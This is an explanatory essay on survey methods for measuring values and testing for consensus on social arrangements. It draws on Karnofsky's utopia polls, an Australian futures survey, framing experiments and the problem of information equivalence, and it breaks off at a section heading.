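# Survey methods for eliciting values and testing for consensus on social arrangements

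## What these surveys measure

In surveys of social arrangements, researchers describe different ways of organising a society, or one of its institutions, and ask people to judge them. A social arrangement covers matters such as who owns what, who decides, and what people are free to do. An option is any arrangement, principle or procedure that respondents judge. It can cover an entire society, from its schools to its property law, or only a committee's voting rule.

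The practical question behind this work is whether nearly everyone, after reading good descriptions of several ways to run a society, would find at least one of them acceptable. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports that none of the utopias he tried on several hundred people averaged 4 or higher on a 5-point scale. How discouraging this is depends on what the people were rating, how their answers were spread around the average, and who they were.

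### Values, preferences and acceptability

Survey researchers need a narrower definition of "values" than the everyday one, which often covers anything a person favours. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), written for the European Social Survey, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty is a value in this sense because a person can care about it at work, in politics and at home. An attitude, by contrast, concerns a particular action, object or situation, such as a new speed limit. Schwartz gives most emphasis to how people rank their values by importance. Nearly any decision serves some values at the expense of others, so a list of a person's values predicts little unless it also shows which she would give up for others.

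The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone who prefers X to Y may think both are excellent or both are dreadful. She also need not have a preference between every pair of options. If she knows which of five options she likes best, she has no reason to rank the other four, and she may be unable to compare some pairs however long she thinks. The encyclopedia's example of such a pair is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

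A judgement of acceptability is about whether a person would be willing to live under a single option, even if she would have chosen something else. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note that researchers studying new technologies define "acceptance", "support" and "acceptability" in different ways, and disagree about whether the words cover behaviour as well as opinion. Readers therefore have to check the exact question before comparing two surveys described as measuring acceptance.

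Suppose Maya shares a flat with two other people and the kitchen is always dirty. When asked how important it is that everyone does a fair share, she says "very". Given a choice between a weekly rota and splitting the cost of a cleaner, she picks the cleaner, because she works late. She says she could accept either, and refuses only the present arrangement, in which whoever minds the mess most ends up cleaning it. Someone who knew only her first answer would probably have guessed that she wanted the rota. If they knew only that she preferred the cleaner, they might have ruled out the rota, although she would accept it quite happily.

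Inferring values from opinions is no safer. Schwartz calls it hazardous because different values can lead to the same opinion. A person who names free speech as the most important goal for her country may be tolerant and curious, or she may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Economic conditions can also affect the answers. A widely used set of four items sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" and found that the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item classifies more people as materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item does so when inflation is high. People's basic values seem unlikely to change with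 the inflation rate. The same caution applies to social arrangements, because two people may accept one for different reasons and disagree about it once conditions change.

Preference and acceptability can also point to different winners. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, study ballots on which voters rank the candidates and also draw a line between those they approve of and those they do not. In one of their examples seven voters judge four candidates:

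| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Approve of | Disapprove of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, C, B, D | A, C, B | D |
| 2 | A, C, D, B | A, C, D | B |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | B, C, D | A |

Candidate A is the favourite of four of the seven voters and beats every rival head to head. But the other three voters find A unacceptable, and A has the fewest approvals of the four candidates. All seven voters approve of C, which is nobody's first choice. A researcher who asks only for rankings will report A, and one who asks only about approval will report C. Brams and Sanver have some sympathy for A, and the voting rule they propose elects A in this case. They warn that a candidate everybody approves of may simply be bland, "a kind of lowest common denominator". The warning also applies to the search for an arrangement that nobody rejects, since an option that commits its authors to very little is easy to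 accept.

Decades ago, social psychologists developed a way to ask people which positions they find acceptable. *Latitude of Rejection* describes the "method of ordered alternatives", in which each respondent goes through the same list of statements four times. She marks the most acceptable statement, then any others that are acceptable or not objectionable, then the most objectionable, and finally any others she objects to. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif, Kelly and colleagues call the statements she accepts her latitude of acceptance, those she objects to her latitude of rejection, and those she leaves unmarked her latitude of noncommitment.

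People with similar sympathies can differ a good deal in what they reject. Sherif and colleagues describe a comparison of twenty Indian students, all favourable to India, ten of them publicly committed nationalists. Each student sorted fifty statements about the country. On average, the nationalists rejected 30 statements and left about 4 unjudged, while the others rejected 15 and left 13 unjudged. A survey that recorded only whether each student was for or against India would have missed this difference. The sample was very small, however, and the students were judging statements about their country, not about institutions.

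The unmarked statements matter too, because having no view differs from consenting. People readily answer questions on subjects they know nothing about. Dreksler and colleagues mention a British Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about a politician the pollsters had made up. Few respondents will have thought about an unfamiliar way to run a society, so a "don't know" option should be standard. In a database of survey questions about AI that Dreksler and colleagues use, only 11% of the questions offer one.

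### Rating scales and averages

Most surveys collect judgements on a rating scale, an ordered set of possible answers. *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design* (2009) reproduces two typical scales. One has five labelled points, from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The other has seven numbered points on defence spending, with labels only at the ends, for spending much less and spending much more. A scale for acceptability might run from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". A respondent who rates options can give two of them the same score or give them all low scores, but if she ranks them, she must put one first even if she dislikes them all.

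Researchers usually report the mean, the sum of the scores divided by the number of answers. For questions about consensus the mean is a poor guide. If a hundred people all choose 3 on a five-point scale, the mean is 3; if fifty choose 1 and fifty choose 5, it is also 3. Real answers can come uncomfortably close to the second pattern. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, a talk on measuring agreement, gives these 1,001 answers on a seven-point scale:

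| Point on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 50 | 159 | 61 | 77 | 57 | 198 | 399 |

The mean is 5.12, but only 57 people chose 5, and only one point on the scale was chosen less often. If these had been ratings of an arrangement, with 7 the most favourable, about 40% of the respondents would have been delighted with it, while 209 people, more than a fifth, would have rated it 1 or 2. The mean alone would have suggested mild general approval.

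Quoting only some of a survey's percentages can mislead readers in the same way. Dreksler and colleagues give an example from Britain's Office for National Statistics. In one of its surveys, 28% of adults said that AI has more risks than benefits and 14% said the reverse. Pessimists were twice as common as optimists, but the largest group, 43%, said that risks and benefits are about equal. Looking at the full distribution of answers avoids this problem.

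### Random sampling and random assignment

Survey researchers use chance for two separate purposes. In random sampling, they draw respondents by lot from a population, and in the simplest form every member has an equal chance of selection. This lets them generalise from the respondents to the rest of the population. In random assignment, they take whatever respondents they have and let chance decide which version of a question each one reads. This lets them attribute differences in the answers to differences between the versions.

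A survey can show what changes people's answers without showing how common those answers are in a country, or the reverse. Suppose 600 volunteers on a website read about a new way of electing a parliament, and a computer picks half of them at random to read an extra sentence on what it would cost. If acceptance is clearly lower in that half, the sentence lowered it, at least among these volunteers. We still don't know how many people in the country would accept the new system, because volunteers on a website may differ from everybody else.

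Those volunteers are typical of the field. An opt-in online panel consists of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. Dreksler and colleagues report that 18% of 112 studies of opinion on AI used probability samples, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Another 39% used online samples and tried to match them to the population by setting quotas for particular groups or giving some answers more weight. The remaining 43% used online samples without quotas or weighting.

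Opt-in panels also contain people who do not answer in earnest. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by Pew, an American polling organisation, which found that 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers, and that these answers tend to be positive. This can inflate measured acceptance. If 5% of a panel say yes to anything, an option that exactly half of the sincere respondents accept will appear to have majority support, at 52.5%. Other respondents give bizarre answers to any question, so a researcher would probably never find literal unanimity, and agreement from nearly all respondents is about the most that can be expected.

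Even a perfect random sample varies with the luck of the draw. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from one such sample to the next. For a share $p$ of $n$ respondents it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 50% of 1,000 respondents give an answer, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters multiply it by 1.96 to get the usual margin of error, here about 3 points either way. If they drew many samples and calculated this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. With only 100 respondents, the standard error is 5 points and the margin nearly 10, so a measured 65% acceptance in a small religious minority is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 55 to 75%.

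The formula covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for the kind of person who joins a panel, bogus answers or confusing questions. A small standard error also doesn't mean that the statistic was well chosen. For Ecker's 1,001 answers, the standard error of the mean (the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number) is about 0.07, so the estimate of the mean is very precise even though the mean describes hardly anyone.

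### The working parts of a survey

Whatever the options are about, researchers go through much the same steps:

1. Write the options, so that respondents can picture each one and none has an unfair advantage in the telling.
2. Randomise: let chance decide which wording or content each respondent sees, and in what order.
3. Collect the answers, in a form that leaves room for outright rejection and for having no view.
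4. Compare groups, for instance by politics, religion, age or country.
5. Apply a consensus criterion, a rule for deciding whether an option has broad support. Broad support means that a stated share of respondents accept the option in every group compared, and not only on average. Researchers do best to fix the rule before they see the data, since almost any set of answers contains some kind of agreement for a person who goes looking afterwards.
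6. Interpret the result, including the quite likely result that no option passes.

Mistakes travel down the list. If the descriptions are slanted, a large random sample will only measure the effect of the slant more precisely.

Opinion surveys matter to developers of AI systems because a single system may talk with people who disagree about politics, religion and how to live, and somebody has to choose how it behaves towards each of them. According to Dreksler and colleagues, one use of opinion research is to show developers what different groups think, which gives them signals about how to shape a model's behaviour.

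Even a flawless survey can show only that the people surveyed agree on an option, not that the option is right or that their agreement gives anyone the authority to impose it. A town's residents might unanimously agree to empty their sewage into the river, but the next town downstream, which nobody surveyed, would still have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for preferences when it separates "A prefers X to Y" from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y.

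## Writing the options: whole societies and single features

Karnofsky needed descriptions of utopias so that he could ask people which they would like. He looked for social scientists who had studied the subject and found only Utopian Studies, a small field with its roots in literary criticism. Its main anthology, Claeys and Sargent's *Utopia Reader*, draws nearly all its texts from fiction. Most of the utopias he found there were very old, and he didn't much want to live in them. At the field's annual conference, he got the impression that people found his use of opinion polls "pretty goofy", and he says they may have been right.

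Karnofsky tested the most appealing of these utopias together with several of his own. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018), he said he had expected people to split along political lines. So he wrote one utopia to sound very libertarian, with everyone free to buy, sell and do anything, and another in which a wise and just government tries to take care of everyone. He recruited his respondents through Positly, an online service that finds people for surveys, and they identified overwhelmingly with the political left.

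Even the best-rated utopia, the freedom-centred one, scored below 4 out of 5. Karnofsky had not expected it to rank first with this sample, and the government-centred one "performed horribly". People rated single features much higher. *Visualizing Utopia* reports averages of 4.5 or higher for "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender". Karnofsky published the full results separately. His two later essays contain only these highlights and omit the average for each utopia, the labels on the scale and the spread of the answers.

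### Why features outscore societies

Even without the spread, an average puts limits on it. If an option has a mean of $m$ on a five-point scale, the share of respondents who gave it $k$ points or fewer is at most

$$\frac{5-m}{5-k}$$

because each of those people falls at least $5-k$ points short of the top score, while the average shortfall is only $5-m$. With a mean of 4.5, at most 25% of respondents can have scored a feature 3 or lower, and at most 17% can have scored it 2 or lower. So very few people in this sample disliked the idea of a world without hunger.

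The same formula sets only a loose limit on how many respondents disliked each utopia. If a utopia had a mean of 3.9, up to 37% of respondents could have scored it 2 or lower. But possibly none did, since the mean would also be 3.9 if 90% chose 4 and 10% chose 3.

Some of the gap between acceptance of single features and acceptance of whole societies is arithmetic. A description of a society is a package whose features people must accept or reject together. If it has ten features, 95% of people accept each one, and objections to different features are unrelated, only about 60% will accept all ten. A respondent who can't stand one feature, such as communal child-rearing, may give the whole society a low score however much she likes the rest.

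The three popular features also mention evils that nearly everyone wants gone, but not how a society would get rid of them. A woman rating "there is no violent conflict" can picture her own town without muggings, but she isn't asked how many police officers this would take or what they would be allowed to do. Researchers therefore learn what she wants but very little about which arrangement she would accept to get it.

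### The promises in the winning description

The freedom-centred description is 74 words long. In the first 39, Karnofsky describes an arrangement in which people who don't interfere with anyone else may do as they please, buy or sell anything, and choose their children's education. In the other 35, he describes good outcomes. Thanks to technology, everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone has strong friendships and feels "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled". A respondent who gave this a 5 may have been endorsing free markets, or she may have liked the idea of being rich and having good friends. The arrangement and the outcomes are confounded, meaning that they vary together, so nobody can tell which produced the answers.

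Karnofsky also tested a version without the happy ending. It came third, according to a reader of the full results. The ending's promises therefore can't explain all of the description's appeal, since respondents liked the bare arrangement better than nearly all the other utopias. But we can't tell from the ranking how far the score fell. Even the shorter version implies abundance, because a person who can do whatever she wants can presumably pay for it. The same reader noticed that the other utopias in the top five also emphasise a lack of scarcity, so abundance may have raised the scores of all the leading options.

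Separating the effect of the arrangement from that of the promises would take at least four descriptions: freedom and government, each with and without the same promises. If freedom beat government by a similar margin in both pairs, the arrangement itself would explain the preference. The margin might instead grow when everyone is rich. People often complain that free markets do little for the poor, and Karnofsky's utopia has no poor people. That could explain why a left-leaning sample liked a libertarian society, though it is only a guess. The essays don't reprint the government description, so readers can't check whether its citizens also had strong friendships and enjoyable days.

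The same problem occurs in less ambitious surveys. A commenter on *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post about online polls, compares two questions about a hypothetical treatment that halts ageing. A larger share of respondents said yes to the question that guaranteed physical and mental health. The commenter suspects that the guarantee made people think about the benefits of lasting health rather than the miseries of old age. To confirm this, researchers would have to assign the two wordings at random.

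It is easy to cite a confounded result as evidence for more than it shows. *What if AI development goes well*, an essay on how institutions governing AI should ideally look, uses Karnofsky's poll as evidence that people dislike utopias that leave no room for different ways of life. The third-placed version gives this claim some support, but the comparison between the winner and its less liberal rivals gives it much less, because the winner's citizens were also rich and happy and had plenty of friends.

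### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks the scores were low mostly because any utopia is hard to describe attractively. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, at jobs they choose each morning, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky finds that the individual sentences describe improvements on most people's lives, but together they make him imagine fake smiles and "a vague, ominous pressure not to complain". He likes the community even less when he learns that it raises children collectively and treats saying thank you as taboo.

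Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias tend to put people off in three ways. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and with it much of what people hope for, joke about and overcome together. They sound homogeneous because describing daily life means picking one way of living, which will suit only a small part of the population, and readers then imagine everyone having to live it. And they sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list if asked, so the description leaves these out and something always seems to be missing. He adds that a description of our own world would probably have horrified most people a thousand years ago.

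An author can avoid much of this by staying abstract. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people form communities of their own choosing and leave when they are unhappy. Karnofsky's winning utopia resembles it. Readers can fill in the details with whatever they like about their own lives, so they have less to object to. But they also have less to picture, which is why Karnofsky thinks such visions aren't very compelling.

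In the second essay, Karnofsky tries to get round this with a series of worlds that move further and further from our own. The most cautious is today's world without cancer, from which readers can also subtract other diseases, hunger and racism. In the next, nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make art, games and scientific discoveries, though they still get jealous and have disappointing careers. A further version adds much greater emotional calm, which he finds makes it sound a little more dull, homogeneous and alien. In the most extreme, everybody is in a state of constant pleasure, which many people consider a dystopia. He also imagines a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds, where people choose which one to live in and on what terms they may change their minds. He expects most readers to find all four worlds unsatisfying, but he finds the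 waiting room fairly satisfying himself.

This account is plausible, but it rests mainly on Karnofsky's own reactions to utopian writing. His essays don't include respondents' reasons for marking a utopia down, and those who disliked the government-centred one may simply have distrusted governments. Researchers could test part of the account by describing one society at several levels of detail and seeing whether ratings drop as detail increases.

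The trade-off is a problem for anyone looking for consensus, because the easiest way to raise agreement is to leave out details. Two parents may both give the highest rating to a society in which people choose their children's education. One pictures a strict religious school, while the other pictures no religious schools at all, because in her experience no sensible person would choose one. They agree on the wording, but each might well reject the society the other has in mind.

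### Rating, ranking and forced choice

Karnofsky's survey could end without a winner because he asked for ratings. A ranking would have produced a winner, and so would a forced choice, in which people must pick one option and cannot answer "none of these". *A public opinion survey of four future scenarios for Australia in 2050*, by Chambers, Costanza and colleagues, used both a ranking and a rating with the same people, so readers can see how much the format matters.

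Chambers and colleagues, most of them at the Australian National University, built their scenarios from two contrasts, individualism versus community and economic growth versus a broader idea of well-being. They called the four resulting futures Free Enterprise, Strong Individualism, Coordinated Action and Community Well-being. These names were blander than those in earlier studies from other places, such as "Fruits for a Few" and "Lame Duck", which were likely to prejudice respondents. They described every future under the same six headings: governance, economy, community, individual well-being, natural environment and built infrastructure. Where a scenario included bad outcomes, they took them from existing research, for instance on the Great Barrier Reef. They wrote a one-page description and a short imaginary news report from 2050 for each future, and tested the names and wording on a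 focus group in advance.

The researchers drew their main sample of 2,083 adults from a market-research database and matched it to the national population. Respondents ranked the four futures and rated how satisfied they would be living in each, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". The researchers counted the rankings in several ways, including a Borda count, which gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last.

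| Scenario | First choice | First or second | Borda points | Would be satisfied | Would be dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Well-being | 46% | 73% | 6,432 | over 60% | 9% |
| Coordinated Action | 19% | 51% | 4,999 | 50% | 13% |
| Free Enterprise | 21% | 38% | 4,752 | 33% | 30% |
| Strong Individualism | 15% | 40% | 4,647 | 32% | 31% |

(The paper gives Free Enterprise's second places as 15% in one sentence and 17% in another, so its 38% could be 36%.)

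Community Well-being ranks first by every method, but the order of the others depends on the method. Free Enterprise is second on first choices, last on first and second choices combined, and third on Borda points. Reporting only first choices would present Free Enterprise as Australians' second-favourite future, even though 30% of them expect to be dissatisfied in it.

The winner's lead also depends on the format. Community Well-being gets more than twice as many first choices as any rival, but it leads Coordinated Action by only about ten points on satisfaction. A forced choice counts even a slight preference as a whole vote. If a hundred people all rate one society 3.2 and another 3.0, the first will win by a hundred votes to none, even though nobody is very keen on either.

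Community Well-being, the clear winner of the Australian survey, would quite possibly have missed the mark of 4 in Karnofsky's survey and counted as another failure there. Chambers and colleagues don't report a mean, but it can be estimated from their percentages. If answers are scored from 1 to 5 and exactly 60% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, the mean lies between about 3.4 and 4.1, depending on how many chose the extreme answers. It reaches 4 only if more than four in five of the satisfied people chose "very satisfied". The comparison is loose, because the two surveys used different descriptions and may have asked different questions.

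Rankings can also exaggerate opposition, because respondents have to put something last. The published totals imply that about 30% of respondents ranked Coordinated Action last, but only 13% expected to be dissatisfied living in it. So at least 17% of the sample ranked it last without expecting to be dissatisfied. A researcher who counted last places as rejections would more than double the estimate of opposition to this future.

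Forced choices also depend on which options are listed. If Chambers and colleagues had added a fifth future very similar to Community Well-being, the two might have split its supporters, and Free Enterprise could have come closer to winning without gaining any supporters. Ratings protect against this problem because a person can give both futures high scores. But some people give fives freely while others never do, and a respondent who rates everything 4 hasn't told the researcher which option she would choose if she could have only one. Asking for both ratings and a forced choice, as Chambers and colleagues did, takes a little more of the respondents' time and gives a much better picture of their preferences.

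The researchers also ran the survey on a public website, where 492 people chose to take part. This group included many more Green Party supporters and more people with postgraduate degrees. Community Well-being again came first, with 47% of first preferences, followed by Coordinated Action with 15%. Free Enterprise fell to 5%. These figures are less reliable than those from the main sample, because the reported first preferences add up to only 72% and the text doesn't account for the rest.

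Chambers and colleagues think the support for all four futures is some evidence that they kept bias in the descriptions down, but this evidence is weak, since an option can lose many supporters to a slanted description and still keep some. Better evidence comes from a questionnaire about life goals. People who cared more about money, image and popularity tended to choose Free Enterprise or Strong Individualism, and those who cared more about personal growth and community tended to choose the other two, so the choices reflected more than quirks of wording. Still, some respondents complained about how the researchers had characterised the scenarios. The winner's name gives their complaint some support, because "Community Well-being", unlike "Strong Individualism", already contains a good outcome.

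### Writing matched options

These surveys suggest some fairly simple rules for writing options that people can compare. The first is to make the descriptions equally long and detailed. A longer text gives readers more to like and more to object to. Karnofsky's winning description is nearly twice as long as its first three sentences, so cutting the promises that follow would also have nearly halved its length. If he is right about vivid utopias, detail matters at least as much, so comparing an abstract description of freedom with a concrete description of government is a poor way to test which one people prefer.

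The promised outcomes should also match if the researcher wants to know whether people value an arrangement for its own sake. If one description says that citizens are prosperous and have good friends, every description should say so, or none should. But many people support markets because they expect markets to make everyone richer, and many others support public provision because they expect the opposite. Telling them that both work equally well removes their main reason for choosing, and some won't believe it. To find out which arrangement people would choose in practice, the researcher needs to give the best available forecast for each option, as Chambers and colleagues tried to do for the Great Barrier Reef.

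Almost nobody is against ending hunger, so a useful question includes what people would have to give up for each option. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions* describes a philosopher's plan for a survey about such conflicts, for example between a slower life with more forests and faster technical progress with more consumer goods. The philosopher asked groups with unusual views of utopia to submit goals and fears for the survey's list, so that it wouldn't rely on one person's idea of what matters. Researchers could go further by letting supporters of each arrangement check its description and letting opponents write what people would have to give up for it.

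Suppose a town wants to know how residents would like children to get places at its schools. A matched pair might look like this:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Parents choose any school in the town. | The council assigns each child a school. |
| What it costs | Popular schools fill up, and some families must travel. | Families who dislike their school cannot change to another. |
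| What to assume | Every child learns to read and write well. | Every child learns to read and write well. |

The corresponding entries have the same number of words, both options have a real drawback, and neither is called "Freedom" or "Fairness". The researcher doesn't argue for either option beforehand, because this could influence the answers. Respondents to *The long term future an attitude survey*, which also used Positly, had read two articles favourable to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. A commenter said the answers showed what people think just after reading such articles, which may differ from what the public thinks.

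The pair still lacks a third option, the way the town allocates places now. Chambers and colleagues offered no such option, but they did ask which scenario Australia was already in. Of the main sample, 38% said Free Enterprise, 26% said Strong Individualism and 16% said Coordinated Action. A vote for Free Enterprise could therefore be for keeping things as they are or for major change, depending on which scenario the respondent thought Australia was in. People who chose Free Enterprise were also more satisfied with their lives, and the researchers wonder whether this is because they think the country is already the way they want it.

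A status quo option also gives the scale a reference point. Karnofsky's essays include no rating for present-day society. If respondents would have rated it 2.5 on average, they see a utopia rated 3.8 as a large improvement, and it hardly matters that the utopia falls short of 4. If they would have rated it 4.2, they prefer present-day society to that utopia.

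## Randomising wording, order and frame

Karnofsky's freedom-centred and government-centred utopias differed in several ways at once, so the ratings couldn't show which difference mattered. Researchers can avoid this with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to one of two versions of a question that differ in only one part. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes randomised wordings in this way in their second survey on settling moral disagreement.

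Suppose a council plans to assign school places itself and expects nine children in ten to get their nearest school. A researcher writes two descriptions of the plan, identical except for one sentence. That sentence is "Nine in ten children will go to their nearest school" in version A and "One in ten children will not go to their nearest school" in version B. A computer picks a version at random for each of 400 residents, who rate the plan from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). The average is 3.5 for version A and 3.1 for version B.

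The two halves should contain similar numbers of parents and of people who dislike the council, so the 0.4-point gap between them is the effect of the wording plus some random noise. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, explains this reasoning.

Each resident reads only one version. Anyone who saw both would probably notice that they describe the same plan and so rate them equally, and the researcher would mostly be measuring people's desire to look consistent. The drawback is that she can't see how a particular person would have answered the other version.

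### The same facts in different words

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how an option is presented. The two school descriptions are equivalent because each implies the other. If people judged only the facts, they would rate both the same.

The classic experiment on equivalent wordings is the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved, and another read about deaths:

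| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose certain programme | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

In both rows, the certain programme saves 200 of the 600 people and the gamble saves 200 on average. Yet the share choosing the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people avoiding risks when they think about gains and taking them when they think about losses.

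The two wordings may not be equivalent, however. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A student could reasonably take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the certain programme better than the gamble. If she took "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die, the gamble would be better. Some of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from students sensibly filling gaps in the text. Researchers describing a social arrangement can close such gaps by stating both outcomes, for example that nine in ten children will go to their nearest school and one in ten will not.

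### Different considerations

Most disputes about wording concern emphasis frames, which bring different considerations to mind. A housing plan can be described as providing homes for young families or as building on fields. Both descriptions may be true, but neither implies the other, so a person can react differently to them without contradicting herself.

The best-documented example comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Respondents hear a list of problems and say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Since 1984 the survey has asked one random group about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) compared the answers of 29,326 people over 15 surveys. The share answering "too little" averaged 43.7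 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor", and the gap stayed between 38 and 47 points.

In 1985, for instance, about 65% of respondents thought the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, and 19% thought it spent too little on welfare. The figures were almost the same in 2014, at 62% and 19% (AP-NORC, 2020).

In an earlier analysis, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith examined the common explanation that "welfare" gets less support than "assistance to the poor" because Americans associate the first term with racial minorities. Respondents with more tolerant racial attitudes favoured more welfare spending, but they favoured more assistance to the poor to almost exactly the same degree, so racial associations couldn't explain the gap between the two wordings.

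Smith found a better clue in people's views on taxes. In 1984, people who thought their own taxes were too high tended to oppose more spending on welfare, but they were slightly more likely than others to favour spending on the poor. Smith concludes that the word "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. His evidence is indirect because the survey had no questions on government waste. The link between views on taxes and views on welfare also disappeared in 1985, a result he treats as an outlier.

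Smith warns that a politician who saw only the welfare figures might conclude that she could cut public assistance with impunity, while one who saw only the other figures might expect strong support for existing programmes. Neither wording is neutral, and neither specifies who would get how much or on what conditions.

Other changes of wording had much smaller effects. In the same experiments, "the space exploration program" and "space exploration" got practically identical answers. "Halting the rising crime rate" attracted on average 10 points more support than "law enforcement", but the gap shrank to under 5 points by 2004. Smith suggests people had noticed that crime was no longer rising, though he could not test this.

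Even the word "welfare" doesn't always affect answers. In a more recent survey, the polling company YouGov asked half its respondents about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. YouGov's questions were about recipients and how well the programmes work, and neither version mentioned "the poor", so the older wording may have drawn sympathy through its mention of the poor rather than the word "assistance".

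### Hearing both sides

Each respondent in these experiments sees only one frame, but people usually hear from both sides in public debate. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman therefore tested the effects of competing frames.

Chong and Druckman (2007) asked people about a proposal to limit urban growth. Other people had rated the strength of several arguments beforehand. One strong argument for the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and one against was its economic cost. Each argument moved opinion towards its own side when people read it alone. When people read both, the effects largely cancelled, and their opinions ended up near those of people who had read neither. An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated, and a weak argument set against a strong one could push opinion further towards the strong one's side.

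In later experiments, including one on anti-terrorism legislation, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A survey that presents both cases on one page avoids this, but in a real campaign people may hear them at different times.

Presenting both sides suits surveys about rival social arrangements because any arrangement that a society seriously considers will have opponents who argue against it. For the school plan, a researcher could randomly assign respondents to four groups, all of which read the description. One group reads nothing else, one also reads the best argument for the plan, one the best argument against it, and one both. The difference between the two one-sided groups shows how far a campaign might move opinion. The responses of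 the group that reads both arguments are the best guide to whether acceptance would survive a debate.

The researcher needs to test the arguments' strength in advance, as Chong and Druckman did, because a page with a weak objection looks balanced but still favours the plan. If two strong arguments cancel out, people may have weighed them carefully, or they may simply have returned to their earlier views.

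### What a label implies

Suppose half the respondents read about a "government-run" clinic and the other half about a privately run one. Some people will picture the government clinic in an older building in a poorer town. If they like it less, they may be reacting to the town they imagined. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the label changed what they imagined.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the missing condition a name and a definition. Let $Z$ be the version a respondent reads, with 1 for "government-run" and 0 for "privately run", and let $B_i$ be what respondent $i$ believes about the background, such as the wealth of the town. The versions are information equivalent if

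$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

This condition means that each person would imagine the same background whichever version she read. If it fails, the experiment still measures the effect of the label correctly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who runs the clinic. Suppose government management itself lowers people's ratings by only 0.1 points, but the label also makes them imagine a poorer town, which lowers their ratings by another 0.3. The experiment will show a drop of 0.4, and a careless reader will attribute all of it to government management.

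Dafoe and colleagues expect such inferences because features go together in the real world, so people who know this can usually make sensible guesses about one from another. To test this, they told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and randomly described it as a democracy or not. They then asked about ten other features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The researchers asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, because most questions of this kind would be useless if respondents thought democracy had made the country rich.

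In the basic version, the label shifted the average answer on all ten features. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a richer, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could make them less willing to attack it.

Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to treat the scenario as general, not about any specific country, had almost no effect. Stating some of the background facts helped with those facts and closely related ones, but people kept guessing about the rest. Researchers can't state every fact, because readers tire and some combinations of facts are hard to believe.

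The most successful remedy was to write a chance event into the story. In this version, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Half the respondents read that the president survived and the country remained a democracy, and the other half read that he died and the army took over. Because chance decided the outcome, respondents had little reason to imagine different backgrounds for the two countries, and most of the imbalance disappeared.

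In this case all the designs led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. A result can therefore still be right when information equivalence is violated, but readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the feature named in the label.

A researcher could adapt the accident to social arrangements by describing two similar towns that drew lots to decide which would have a government-run clinic. But when Dafoe and colleagues told respondents in an experiment on subsidised childcare that their employer gave out places by lottery, some imbalance remained. They suggest that winners may have inferred that the firm offered many places, and losers that it offered few.

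The researcher also has to decide which beliefs count as background. Beliefs about the town's wealth before the clinic opened clearly do, but beliefs about long queues may not, because government management could cause the queues.

### Order and agreement

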